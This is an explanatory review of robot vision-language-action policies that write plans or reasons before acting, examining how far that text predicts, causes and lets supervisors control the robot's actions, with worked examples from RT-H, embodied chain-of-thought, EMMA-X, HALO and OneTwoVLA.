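# Robot policies that write plans before they act: how far the text predicts, explains and controls the actions

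## What these robot policies are and what is asked of their written plans

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a program that controls a robot using camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. It is built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Engineers train this model further on recordings of robots doing tasks so that it outputs motor commands. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named the category in *RT-2*.

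Some robot policies generate text before they generate motor commands. The text may be a plan, a phrase describing the current step, or a list of the objects in view with their positions. All the text that comes before an action is called the policy's reasoning chain. Developers add it partly because it can raise the success rate and partly because people can read it. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that the works that introduced this design present the text as an interface for oversight, which a supervisor reads to learn what the robot is about to do and edits if it is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from robot arms, in simulation and in laboratories, and a smaller share comes from driving models.

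### From image and instruction to motor command

A language model produces tokens (words or pieces of words), but a robot arm needs numbers, so Brohan and colleagues wrote the numbers as tokens in their model RT-2. Each action consists of three shifts in the gripper's position, three rotations, the gripper's opening, and a flag that ends the episode. They divided the range of each continuous value into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin. A motor command then becomes a string of eight integers, in which the three shifts might be "128 91 241". If a shift can span ten centimetres, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. The model learns to produce such a string when asked what the robot should do, much as it would answer a question about a photograph. During control, the software restricts it to tokens that stand for valid actions. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters,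 was slow, running at one to three actions a second.

The other route keeps the numbers continuous. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, added 300 million parameters, which they call the action expert, to a vision-language model of 3 billion. The action expert produces an action chunk, here a run of 50 consecutive actions, all at once. It starts from random noise, $A^0$, and shifts the noise towards a plausible motion in ten small steps:

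$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

The index $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). The observation $o$ is all the information the robot receives, which in π0 is the images, the language command and the joint angles. The term $v_\theta$ is the direction of change that the network learned from demonstrations. This method, called flow matching, is a variant of diffusion, which many image generators use.

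A simpler network could output one value per dimension. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) notes that such a network tends to learn the mean of the demonstrated actions. The mean may be physically impossible. If half of the demonstrators move around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through the cup. Diffusion and flow matching can represent both paths and produce one of them. π0 controlled robots at up to 50 actions a second. *ActionCache* (2026) describes flow-based policies as a prominent class of recent policies. In any policy, the action generator is the part that turns inputs into motor commands.

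### How the writing and the acting came together

Robot control systems first used text to choose among skills that engineers had already built. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a mobile robot in a kitchen, a set of short skills such as "pick up the sponge", and a language model that could not see the room. A language model on its own may well respond to a request for help with a spill by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the kitchen does not contain. Their system, SayCan, therefore used two estimates for every skill. The language model estimated how likely the skill's description was as the next step of the instruction, and a separately trained value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplied the two, ran the skill with the highest product, and added its description to the prompt. It repeated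 this process until the highest-scoring phrase was "done". According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), *Inner Monologue* (2022) extended the idea by adding feedback from the environment to the planner's prompt as text.

In a system like SayCan, the text controls the robot because the chosen phrase selects the skill that runs. But somebody has to script or train those skills separately, which limits how far the approach scales.

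Researchers then moved the writing and the acting into one system. Brohan and colleagues built a version of RT-2 that reasoned in words before it acted and could work out that a rock would do as an improvised hammer. Hu and Clune trained a model to predict a task in words and then an action conditioned on those words. Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2024. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had the policy write a short motion phrase, such as "move arm forward", before each action. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had the policy write a much longer chain of reasoning, from the plan down to the pixel coordinates of the objects.

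### The route around the text

Belkhale and colleagues write such a policy as a product of two factors:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o, g) = \pi(z \mid o, g)\cdot\pi(a \mid o, g, z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, treated as a probability distribution over its outputs. The observation $o$ is what the robot senses, chiefly camera images; $g$ is the instruction; $z$ is the text; and $a$ is the action or chunk of actions. So $\pi(z \mid o, g)$ is the probability that the policy writes text $z$ given the observation and the instruction, and $\pi(a \mid o, g, z)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$ given the observation, the instruction and the text.

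This looks like a pipeline with the text in the middle. But the equation is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any system that puts out a text and an action, including one in which the two have nothing to do with each other. What counts is the list of inputs to the acting factor. It contains $z$, and it also contains $o$ and $g$, which is everything the policy had when it wrote $z$. Training can therefore end up at

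$$\pi(a \mid o, g, z) = \pi(a \mid o, g) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and in that case the robot moves in exactly the same way whatever the text is.

A designer could try to make the action generator depend on the written plan by hiding the image and the instruction from it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar ideal, in which each stage of the reasoning depends only on the stage before it and the action depends only on the last stage. This is hardly workable for a robot arm, because a phrase like "move arm forward" doesn't specify the speed or the exact direction. Belkhale and colleagues let the action generator see the scene and the task for this reason. The generator needs the image to aim the arm, but the image also allows it to act without relying on the text.

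Ordinary training also does little to discourage the shortcut of choosing actions from the image and instruction without using the text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tune their policy on a weighted sum of two errors, one for the text and one for the action, and they point out that no term rewards actions for achieving what the text describes. Text and scene also almost always match in the training data. When a demonstrator picks up a soup can, the instruction names the can, the image shows the gripper closing in on it, and the label describes the same thing. A network that finds the target from the image and the instruction may score about as well as one that finds it from the label. How well the shortcut works probably depends on the kind of text. Belkhale and colleagues compute their motion phrases from the recorded movement, so a phrase can indicate which way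 the demonstrator went next, which the image does not show.

### Prediction, cause and control

Zawalski and colleagues told their robot to pick up a screwdriver. The policy's text labeled a bounding box around a hammer as "screwdriver", and the arm reached for the hammer.

The box in the text showed where the arm would go before it moved, so in that sense the text predicted the action. The text also appears to explain the mistake, since the policy mislabelled the hammer and then reached for it, but there are two possible causes. The action generator may have taken its target from the box in the text. Alternatively, the part of the network that processes the image may have confused the two tools, causing the errors in the text and the action separately. In that case, the robot would have reached for the hammer even with different text or none.

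To test whether the text causes the action or only predicts it, someone has to change the text and leave everything else alone. They could keep the image and the instruction the same, move the "screwdriver" box to the real screwdriver, and see where the arm goes. If it goes to the screwdriver, the text is among the causes of the action. If it still goes to the hammer, the text predicted the action without causing it. Zawalski and colleagues write that the model could produce a plan and still deviate from it in the final action, but that in practice the text often correlates strongly with what the robot does. We would expect a strong correlation in either case, so it doesn't show whether the text causes the action. If the text predicts the action only because both share an error, a supervisor can rely on it only as long as they go wrong together, which they may not do in a scene unlike the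 training data.

Control means that a person can change the robot's behaviour by changing its text while it runs. This requires a causal link from the text to the actions, but the new text must also arrive in time, and the robot must be capable of the motion the text calls for. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning correctable if a monitor can detect and repair bad text as the policy generates it, and actionable if the repaired text changes the behaviour in the intended direction. Two of its examples show that a policy can have one property without the other.

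In their driving example, a car controlled by a policy called Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a junction where its left-turn arrow was yellow and the light for traffic going straight was green. The policy wrote that it should accelerate because the light was green. When the researchers substituted text that identified the yellow arrow and called for a stop, the predicted path changed to a deceleration, and its average distance from the reference path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres (taking the best of six samples in each case). In the other example, a robot-arm policy called DeepThinkVLA wrote that the gripper was holding a box of cream cheese when it was not. The researchers replaced this with a correct description and an instruction to pick up the box, but the next chunk of actions hardly changed.

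The text does influence DeepThinkVLA's actions. Trinh and colleagues found that renaming the object in the policy's text could send the arm to a different object. Actions can evidently depend strongly on one kind of statement, such as which object to take, and weakly on another, such as whether the gripper is already holding it, so testing one kind of edit is not enough to characterise a policy.

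### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

The literature has one word, faithfulness, for a sound link between text and action, and authors use it for two different properties.

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the physical outcome of a robot's actions matches what its text described. Their example of a gap in faithfulness is a policy that correctly plans to pick up a can of soup and then grasps the cream cheese. A plainer name for this property is agreement. They present it as the robot counterpart of faithfulness in language models, but there the word refers to whether the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the answer.

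Foutter and colleagues use a definition closer to the language-model sense. They call a policy mechanistically faithful if its text mediates the computation of the action, and they define this through an intervention. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a driving policy's text, the car's path must become a right turn, with no remaining channel through which the image could restore the original course. Read strictly, this definition excludes any policy whose action generator can still steer by the image alone. A weaker condition, which can be called causal dependence, is more useful for robot arms. It requires that, with all other inputs fixed, a change in the text changes the action in the way the new text describes.

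Either property can occur without the other, as the screwdriver example shows. If the arm took its target from the mislabelled box, the action depended causally on the text, but the gripper did not end up holding a screwdriver as announced, so a check that compares the plan with the result would record a failure. If the policy instead labels the screwdriver correctly and picks it up, but finds it from the image and the instruction alone, the same check would record a success even though the text had no effect on the action.

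Foutter and colleagues make the second point formally. They prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a mechanistically faithful policy must produce text that is consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action. The converse fails, they note, because a policy can pass every such check while computing the action by a path that bypasses the text. They call such text a post-hoc rationalization. They still train with a consistency score because, they say, interventions on the text are generally impractical to optimise directly.

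## Choosing what the robot writes and labelling the training data

A recording of a robot doing a task contains camera images, an instruction, the motor commands and the measured position of the arm, but no plan or reasons. Developers who want a policy to write plans and reasons have to decide what the text should cover and then label every moment of every recording with it. A large dataset has millions of these moments, so other programs write nearly all of the labels, and they do so after the robot has finished. This affects what a supervisor can infer from the finished policy's text.

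### Formats from coarse to fine

The coarsest text in common use is a plan for the whole task. A plan doesn't identify the step the robot is on, so developers usually add a subtask label, which describes the current step in a short phrase such as "pick up the soup can".

Some policies also track progress by filling in a template with three parts: the plans, what has been done, and "now I need to do". A policy making tea might write that it plans to add a tea bag, two spoons of sugar and then water, that it has added the tea bag and one spoon of sugar, and that it now needs to add the second spoon. A cup with one spoon of sugar looks much like a cup with two, so the current image is little help in keeping count. The text can serve as a memory, provided the software feeds it back to the policy at the next step.

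RT-H writes a short movement phrase, called a language motion, before each action. Language motions are more detailed than subtask labels. Belkhale and colleagues chose this level of detail because tasks that sound different often share movements. For example, the robot moves in the same way to pour from a cup as to pick up a can of coke until it has grasped the object. RT-H prompts a single model twice, first for the skill the robot should use for the task, and then for the action it should take, given the task and that skill.

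Grounded descriptions, which tie words to places in the image, are the most fine-grained. They may give an object's name with the pixel coordinates of a box around it, or the pixel position of the gripper.

Embodied chain-of-thought covers most of these levels in one text. Zawalski and colleagues trained their policy to write six fields in a fixed order, followed directly by the motor command. The table shows a full chain, slightly shortened, that the policy wrote while putting a mushroom in a cup.

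| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TASK | The instruction in other words | Put the mushroom in the white cup. |
| PLAN | The steps of the task | Move to the mushroom, pick it up, move to the cup, put it in. |
| SUBTASK | A reason, then the current step | The mushroom is picked up, so the cup is next. Move to the cup. |
| MOVE | A reason, then a language motion | The cup is positioned below the arm. Move down. |
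| GRIPPER | The gripper's pixel position | [111, 61] |
| OBJECTS | Objects in view, each with the corners of its box | white cup [124, 25, 176, 113]; wooden table [13, 21, 241, 248]; wooden table [10, 21, 249, 250] |

The plan in each label was meant to list only the remaining steps. This plan still begins with the mushroom, which the robot has already picked up according to the next field, so a reader has to use SUBTASK to tell which step the robot is on.

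The last two fields are meant to make a fairly small model attend to the image. From the familiar camera position, a version of the policy that wrote only about plans and subtasks succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 66% for the version that wrote the whole chain. Zawalski and colleagues chose the fields and their order by intuition and write that they did not explore the alternatives exhaustively. They tried one variant, in which the object boxes come right after the plan and the policy writes the gripper's next four positions as well as the current one. An operator can draw those positions on the camera image to see roughly where the policy predicts the arm will go.

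### Computing a phrase from a movement

Belkhale and colleagues found that people labelling language motions described the same movement inconsistently, misplaced the transitions between movements, and misjudged directions because of the camera angle. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, did not produce reasonable phrases either. The researchers therefore computed the phrases from the robot's recorded positions.

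The robot's movement has nine components: three for the arm's position, three for its rotation, two for the mobile base and one for the gripper. Each component corresponds to a pair of opposite words, such as "up" and "down". The rule drops every component below a threshold, orders the rest by size and joins their corresponding words.

Suppose the robot's pose changes as follows between two moments. The numbers are invented and scaled so that the components are comparable, and the threshold is 0.10.

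| Component | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arm forward | 0.62 | keep: "move arm forward" |
| Arm left | 0.04 | drop |
| Arm down | 0.08 | drop |
| Largest of the three rotations | 0.03 | drop |
| Base | 0 | drop |
| Gripper closing | 0.31 | keep: "close gripper" |

The forward movement is larger than the gripper's, so it comes first in the phrase "move arm forward and close gripper". If the gripper had closed by 0.75 instead, "close gripper" would have come first. The phrase omits the arm's slight downward movement, but a threshold of 0.05 would have added "down". Such combinations produce more than 2,500 different phrases, and the developers used the same settings for every task.

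Zawalski and colleagues use a simpler version for their MOVE field. They compare the robot's position with its position four steps later, drop components below 0.03, and write the rest in a fixed order that starts with forward or backward and ends with the gripper. The word order therefore doesn't show which movement is largest. Each of the six components can go one way, go the other way or stay below the threshold, which gives $3^6 = 729$ possible phrases. Only 54 phrases each make up more than 0.1% of the labels.

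The most common label is "stop" (26.9%), which means that no component passed the threshold. A slow final approach to an object can also get this label, so a supervisor who reads "stop" can't assume that the arm will stay still.

### How much detail to ask for

Belkhale and colleagues describe a trade-off in how detailed the text should be. More detailed text gives more guidance to the part of the policy that produces the action, but it is harder for the policy to predict.

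For computed phrases the trade-off has an exact form. Let $c$ stand for the image and the instruction, $A$ for the action and $Z$ for the phrase, and let $H(X \mid c)$ be the entropy of $X$ given $c$, which measures how uncertain $X$ remains once $c$ is known. If the phrase depends only on the action, then the action fixes the phrase, and the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(A \mid c) = H(Z \mid c) + H(A \mid c, Z).$$

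The left side is the total uncertainty, which depends only on the demonstrations. A more detailed phrase raises the first term on the right and lowers the second by the same amount. If the phrase were always "do the task", it would be trivial to write, but the action generator would still have to resolve all of the uncertainty. If the phrase spelled out the motor command, writing it would be as hard as acting. Because the total doesn't change with the level of detail, any benefit from an intermediate level has to come from easier learning, for instance because many tasks share the same phrases.

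The measured errors are consistent with this. Belkhale and colleagues computed the mean squared error of predicted actions on recordings of kitchen tasks held back from training. The error was 30.2 for RT-2, which writes no phrase, 24.9 for RT-H with its own phrases, and 17.9 for RT-H when given the correct phrases. On a more varied set of tasks, the three errors were 27.7, 23.6 and 17.8. So the phrase helps even when the policy has to guess it, and wrong guesses account for a good part of the remaining error. We should expect some of the drop to 17.9 whatever the policy had learned, because the correct phrase is derived from the action the model has to predict.

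Even the correct phrase leaves much of the movement unspecified. Across all the moments labelled "move arm forward", the forward component averaged 7.7 with a standard deviation of 6.2, and the arm often rotated as well.

Two other experiments tested whether the intermediate step should be in words. In one, the researchers replaced the phrases with 256 clusters of similar actions. The policy did slightly worse on average but better at opening and closing a jar of pistachios, the hardest tasks. They suspect that the clusters describe the action more finely than the phrases do and are harder to predict. In the other, they replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number. Performance dropped much further, although the numbers distinguished exactly the same movements. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so what the policy learns about one can carry over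 to the other, but arbitrary numbers have no such overlap. Words therefore seem to help the policy learn, as well as being readable to people.

A developer could use more detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", or phrases that refer to objects, such as "grasp the object handle". A phrase that names the target would probably be more useful to a supervisor than a direction. But the robot's position record doesn't include object names, so labels that use them need human annotators or reliable object tracking. Belkhale and colleagues left these labels to future work.

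### Labelling 2.5 million moments

Labelling the full chain of embodied chain-of-thought takes more than a rule. Zawalski and colleagues built a pipeline that took seven days to label Bridge V2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a small robot arm by remote control. The collection has more than 2.5 million transitions, each an observation and the action that followed.

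1. A vision-language model, Prismatic-7B, describes the things in the scene and how they are arranged.
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, takes the instruction and this description as its search text and returns a box for each thing it finds. The pipeline keeps a box if the detector's confidence is above 0.3 for the box and above 0.2 for the match with the words. These boxes fill the OBJECTS field.
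3. The rule described above turns the recorded positions into a MOVE phrase for each step.
4. Two more vision models find the gripper in the images. The pipeline matches these pixel positions with the gripper's recorded positions in space and estimates, separately for each recording, how points in space map to points in the image. It then uses this mapping to fill in GRIPPER. No one has to know where the camera stood.
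5. A large language model, Gemini 1.0, receives the instruction, the scene description and the list of MOVE phrases. It writes the plan, assigns a subtask to every step, and adds short reasons for each subtask and each move.

The wording of the request in the last step matters a lot. Zawalski and colleagues told Gemini that it had trained an optimal policy and that the robot had completed the task. They listed the moves in order and asked for reasoning that justified each one and was consistent with what the robot had done. They asked for the reasoning to include "the premises that allow inferring the direction of each move" and the locations of relevant objects.

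### Explanations from outside

The motion phrases in the training data summarise what the arm did next. They may be rough, but they are based on measurements. The reasons are conjectures that Gemini generated without images, from a description of the scene, a list of moves and the information that the task had succeeded. Nobody asked the person who steered the arm why they moved it as they did, and the policy that would later learn from the reasons did not yet exist, so the reasons are neither the demonstrator's nor the policy's own.

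The policy is then trained to write what Gemini would have written. When it later writes "The cup is positioned below the arm", it is imitating Gemini's explanation. It has not been trained to report its own computation, and the phrase "now I need to do" is in the first person only because the template is worded that way. The text may still guide the robot's actions, but the labelling method doesn't show how much.

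Some of what these policies write clearly imitates their training labels. Ganai, Luo and colleagues trained policies on the same labels and printed several of the resulting chains in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026). Every object list in those chains includes a visible object named "the robot task", with a bounding box. The name probably comes from the first step of the labelling pipeline, where the prompt asking for a scene description began with "The robot task is". The phrase seems to have ended up in the descriptions, and the detector returned a box for it. Another chain is full of double asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold type. Gemini had been asked to format part of its answer that way, and the policy presumably learned the formatting from those labels.

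Reasons written in this way can also match the movement but not the scene. An annotator who can't see the image may justify "move left" with "the cup is to the left", wherever the cup is. The mushroom chain has the same pattern. It places the cup below the arm and the move is down, but the person watching that robot objected that the cup was in front of the gripper. A supervisor should probably trust a location in the OBJECTS field more than one in a reason, because the labels for OBJECTS came from a detector that had the image.

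Labels written afterwards have two further problems. First, Gemini had the moves of the whole recording in its input when it wrote the reason for the third step, so a reason can depend on later events that the policy can't see when it has to write its own. Second, every request described a success, so a policy trained on such labels gets little practice in writing that a grasp has failed, unless a demonstrator happened to fumble and recover. In the example from Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA wrote incorrectly that it was holding a box of cream cheese. Training on such labels would be expected to cause this sort of error, although DeepThinkVLA's labels may have come from a different source.

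### Giving the annotator the images

An obvious improvement is to let the annotating model see the recording. In *EMMA-X*, Sun, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe a Bridge V2 recording in which the robot has already begun to grasp the cover of a pot, but the text-only pipeline still labels the step "Move to silver pot cover". They attribute such errors to Gemini's lack of visual information.

Images alone were not enough, though. When they asked Gemini to label single frames, the labels were noisy, probably because one frame has too little context. So they first cut each recording into segments in which the arm does roughly one thing. A clustering algorithm groups moments that are close together according to the distance

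$$d(i,j) = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert + \lambda \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert + \beta\,|t_i - t_j|,$$

where $p$ is the gripper's position, $r$ its orientation and $t$ the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.03$. The time term keeps two visits to the same place apart. A new segment starts when the cluster changes or when the gripper opens or closes, and an average recording has about seven segments. Gemini 1.5 Pro then receives the images segment by segment and gives each segment a subtask and a reason. For the pot cover it produced four subtasks: positioning over the cover, grasping it, lifting and moving it, and placing it on the pot.

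EMMA-X also uses the segments to create a new kind of text. Before acting, the policy writes where the gripper should be at the start of the next segment and how to get there, including distances such as the number of steps to move left. This text is more detailed than a language motion and describes movement further ahead.

Sun and colleagues tested parts of the design on a real arm, with ten trials for each of six instructions. On instructions involving spatial relations, the full policy succeeded 70% of the time. Success fell to 20% when they split the recordings into segments only where the gripper opened or closed, and to 10% when they left out the subtasks and the reasoning but kept the predicted positions and movements. The first drop doesn't isolate the value of more accurate subtask labels, because the segments also determine the positions that the policy learns to predict. The second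 doesn't show whether the reasons helped, because the subtask and the scene description were removed along with them.

The policy in *HALO* (Shou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) produces an image as well as text. To label the training data, the pipeline first computes motion phrases using a rule modelled on RT-H's. A newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then writes a plan, divides the recording into subtasks and supplies the reasoning for each. The last frame of each subtask becomes a visual subgoal, which shows how the scene should look when the subtask is complete. At run time the policy writes its reasoning, generates the subgoal image and then acts.

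They evaluated HALO on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In the hard setting, with randomised scenes that the policy had not trained on, the results were these:

| What the policy produces before acting | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and subgoal image | 80.5% | 26.4% |
| Text only | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Subgoal image only | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| Neither | 75.3% | 21.2% |

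Text alone adds about one percentage point in both clean and randomised scenes. The image alone helps in clean scenes but does some harm in randomised ones, perhaps because the policy generates misleading pictures of unfamiliar scenes. Using both works better than using either alone. A supervisor could find a picture of the intended result easier to check than a sentence. The picture's label is also a real frame from the recording, so no annotator had to invent it.

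The reasons in both projects are still explanations written after the robot acted. Sun and colleagues, too, told Gemini that the robot had completed its task. An annotator with images can describe the scene more accurately, but it has no access to what makes the policy choose an action.

### Keeping only the text that helps predict the action

Ganai and colleagues instead accept that developers don't know which fields are useful, and use a model's own predictions to choose them. They start with the fields in embodied chain-of-thought, leaving out the restated task. They count seven because they treat the reasons for subtasks and the reasons for moves as separate fields.

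The method has two stages. The first stage creates several versions of the text for each demonstration and randomly leaves out fields, each with probability 0.2 in the robot-arm experiments. It then trains one model on these texts in two roles. As the "prior", the model takes the context $C$ (the image and the instruction) and produces the text $Z$ and then the action $A$, as a policy would. As the "posterior", it takes the context and the recorded action and produces a text that could explain the action.

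In the second stage, the posterior proposes a number of texts for each demonstration, and each text receives the weight

$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z, A \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)} = p(A \mid C, Z)\,\frac{p(Z \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability in its role as prior and $q$ its probability as posterior. The first factor on the right is high if the text makes the recorded action likely. The fraction lowers the weight of text that is much easier to write once the action is known, which is exactly the problem with hindsight in Gemini's reasons. The software picks one text at random in proportion to the weights, and the researchers train the final policy on the texts it picked.

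To see why this favours useful fields, compare the texts that include a certain field with those that lack it. Chance decided whether the field was present, whatever the action was, so on average the fraction cancels out of the comparison. What remains, averaged over the demonstrations, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(A \mid C, \text{with the field}) - \log p(A \mid C, \text{without it})\right].$$

Ganai and colleagues call this the information benefit of the field. Fields with a positive benefit appear more often in the selected texts, and those with a negative benefit appear less often. Nobody has to judge the quality of the text, and the robot doesn't have to try anything out.

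On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks, a small policy succeeded 75.9% of the time without any text, 78.6% with all seven fields, and 79.5% with the selected text. Selecting text improved success by less than one point over using all seven fields, so its main benefit was reducing the average length from 257 tokens to 129.

The researchers also applied the method to object lists alone. A policy that listed every object reached 76.1%, barely better than one that wrote no text, and a policy that listed selected objects reached 80.3%. They also measured how many lists contained only objects that appeared in separately produced plans and other text about the task. Selection raised this share from 0.03% to 25%, so three in four lists still included something irrelevant.

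On a real arm, the researchers compared a policy trained on all the fields with one trained on selected text. Both skipped the text and acted immediately, so any difference came from training. On familiar tasks, each policy succeeded in 35 of 39 trials. With unfamiliar target objects, the policy trained on everything succeeded in 14 of 39 trials and the one trained on selected text in 29. With distracting objects in the scene, the counts were 25 and 30, a difference that could easily be chance. It seems that irrelevant text in the training data can make a policy worse at handling new objects, even if the policy writes no text at run time.

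On LIBERO-90, the move, the gripper position and the subtask remained in the texts most often, while object lists remained in only about 20% of them. The short labels for subtasks and moves remained more often than the reasons attached to them, and Ganai and colleagues conclude that the reasons are redundant for predicting the action. This makes sense if many reasons merely restate the move. A policy optimised in this way therefore tends to stop giving reasons, which a supervisor might have most wanted to read. The loss may be smaller than it looks, given where those reasons came from.

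This kind of selection somewhat discourages the shortcut of ignoring the text, because it favours a field only if the model predicts the action better with it. But the software measures that improvement in the first model and on recorded demonstrations, where the text and the scene nearly always match. The final policy gets ordinary training on the selected texts, so it can still learn to ignore them.

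The choice of fields also depends on the robot. For legged and wheeled robots finding a path, the method tended to keep text about proposed movements and about what the terrain allows the robot to do, and the score for matching an expert's path rose from 19.6 with all fields to 39.4. For driving, it tended to keep goals and constraints, and the average collision rate fell from 0.38% to 0.30%. As a check, Ganai and colleagues added a useless field, a subjective description of the weather, to the navigation data. It was kept less often than any other field but still appeared in about 37% of the selected texts. Fields in that experiment were randomly omitted half the time, so without filtering it would have appeared in about 50%.

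## Connecting the text to the part that generates actions

The text can affect the robot only if it reaches the action generator. Developers have connected the two in several ways, which a supervisor can compare by asking what else the action generator receives and whether an edit to the text reaches it. An edit reaches the action generator if the new words change its numerical inputs. An engineer can usually determine this from the design, but finding out whether the arm then moves differently takes an experiment.

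The designs differ mainly in whether the part that writes the plan passes words or hidden states to the part that generates actions. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and most of these policies, computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at each layer. Hidden states draw on those of earlier tokens through an operation called attention. The hidden states for the word "cup" in a robot's plan therefore depend on the camera image, the instruction and the preceding text as well as the word itself.

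### One stream of text and action tokens

Embodied chain-of-thought is the simplest design because the policy generates its reasoning and the motor command as one stream of tokens. Every action token can depend on the image, the instruction and all of the reasoning text. A person can read all the reasoning before the arm moves if the software displays it and waits.

To change the text, the software has to pause the policy before the first action token, replace the words and let the policy continue from the new ones. Transformer software normally stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, so it also has to recompute these from the first changed word on.

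An edit early in the chain can leave later fields out of date. If a person changes the gripper's target in the SUBTASK field from the mushroom to the cup, the MOVE field still gives the direction to the mushroom, so the policy has to act on contradictory text. It is safer to delete everything after the edit and have the policy write it again.

### Two questions to the same model

RT-H separates writing from acting by prompting one model twice, first for a language motion and then for an action. Belkhale and colleagues insert the language motion into the second question as ordinary words. If the task is to close a jar, the second question is what action the robot should take to close it, "with current skill: move arm forward".

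The second question contains the image, the task and the phrase the model chose in answer to the first. The model doesn't reuse the hidden states it computed while choosing the phrase. This makes the phrase easy to edit, because the software can put a typed phrase into the second question and the model will process it just as it would its own.

The researchers compared this with RT-H-Joint, which answers a single question with the phrase followed by the action. The two differ in where the phrase enters the network. The underlying model has an encoder, which processes the whole input together, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time using the encoder's output. In RT-H, the phrase goes into the encoder along with the image, so it can influence how the network processes the image. In RT-H-Joint, the encoder has finished processing the image before the decoder writes the phrase.

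On recordings held back from training, RT-H-Joint's predicted actions had a mean squared error of 28.2 for kitchen tasks and 25.4 for the more varied ones. Both errors were higher than RT-H's and lower than RT-2's. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the route through the encoder may explain RT-H's advantage. But on the real robot, RT-H and RT-H-Joint performed comparably over 80 trials each. RT-H-Joint succeeded at least once on all eight test tasks and RT-H on six. Ease of editing therefore seems a better reason than accuracy for asking two questions.

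Generating the phrase and then the action would double the computing time at every step. RT-H instead learns to predict the phrase one step ahead, so it can compute the current action and the next phrase together. An operator can therefore see each phrase one step before the action that uses it. If RT-H runs at about the speed of the largest RT-2, one to three actions a second, that gives at most a second's warning. The phrase is also based on a slightly older image than the action is.

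### Text that stays in force between actions

A policy doesn't have to write before every action. Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *OneTwoVLA*, built one that writes only at certain moments, such as when it has finished a subtask or detected an error, and otherwise acts on the last text it wrote. At each step the policy does the following:

1. It receives the current camera images, the images from the last time it wrote, the instruction and its latest text. It then generates one of two marker tokens, which stand for reasoning and for acting.
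2. After the marker for reasoning, it writes a new text containing a scene description, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step. This replaces the old text.
3. After the marker for acting, an action expert of the kind used in π0 produces a continuous action chunk.

In symbols, writing and acting are

$$R' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I_t, I_{\text{ref}}, \ell, R), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I_t, I_{\text{ref}}, \ell, R, s_t),$$

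where $R$ is the latest text and $R'$ its replacement, $I_t$ the current images, $I_{\text{ref}}$ the images from the last time the policy wrote, $\ell$ the instruction, $s_t$ the measured state of the robot, and $A_t$ the action chunk.

The text is stored as plain words between steps, and the policy processes it again whenever it acts. The software could therefore replace $R$ with a person's version, and the next chunk would take the new text as input. Processing text is also much faster than writing it. Computing a chunk with 200 tokens of input took about 0.10 seconds, whereas writing 200 tokens took 4.4 seconds. The robot's actions might change gradually, because the robot executes a weighted average of overlapping chunks, some of which would still come from the old text. Lin and colleagues instead have the software add a user's remarks to the instruction, and the policy can then rewrite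 its own text in response.

A person reading the text has to remember that it may be out of date. In one 183-second trial of a cooking task, the policy wrote five times, so each text was in use for over half a minute on average. During that time, a phrase such as "to the left of the gripper" may become wrong because the gripper has moved. For this reason, Lin and colleagues give the policy the images from when the text was written. An operator's display should probably show those images too.

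Their training method may also weaken the link between text and action. Around the moments when the text needs updating, they include examples where the policy must predict the demonstrator's action from the old text, so that the robot still acts correctly if it rewrites the text late. But these examples also train the policy to take the right next step when its text describes the previous one, which is close to teaching it to disregard the text at those moments.

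In another experiment, the text contained information missing from both the image and the instruction. Two identical cubes stood on the left and right of a table, with two identical bottles behind them. The instruction was only "grasp the cube" or "grasp the bottle", but the training text for OneTwoVLA named the side. The objects and the gripper started in the same positions each time. OneTwoVLA took the left cube 9 times and the right cube 11 times, and the left bottle 8 times and the right bottle 12 times. π0, which Lin and colleagues trained without the text, always took the object on the right.

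They attribute the variation to the random sampling of words. In their account, the policy wrote that it would take the left or the right object, and the arm took the object named. This is good evidence that the text can determine the action in this design. The case is a favourable one, though, because the policy could not learn the usual shortcut of finding the target from the image and the instruction.

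### A subtask label and an action expert

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed π0.5, a successor to π0, which writes much less. According to Lin and colleagues, a single model predicts a subtask before each action, and they consider this kind of reasoning simple and limited in information. The data path has three steps:

1. The vision-language model processes the images and the instruction and writes a subtask label.
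2. The label becomes part of the prompt for the next action.
3. The action expert draws on the vision-language model's hidden states through attention and produces an action chunk.

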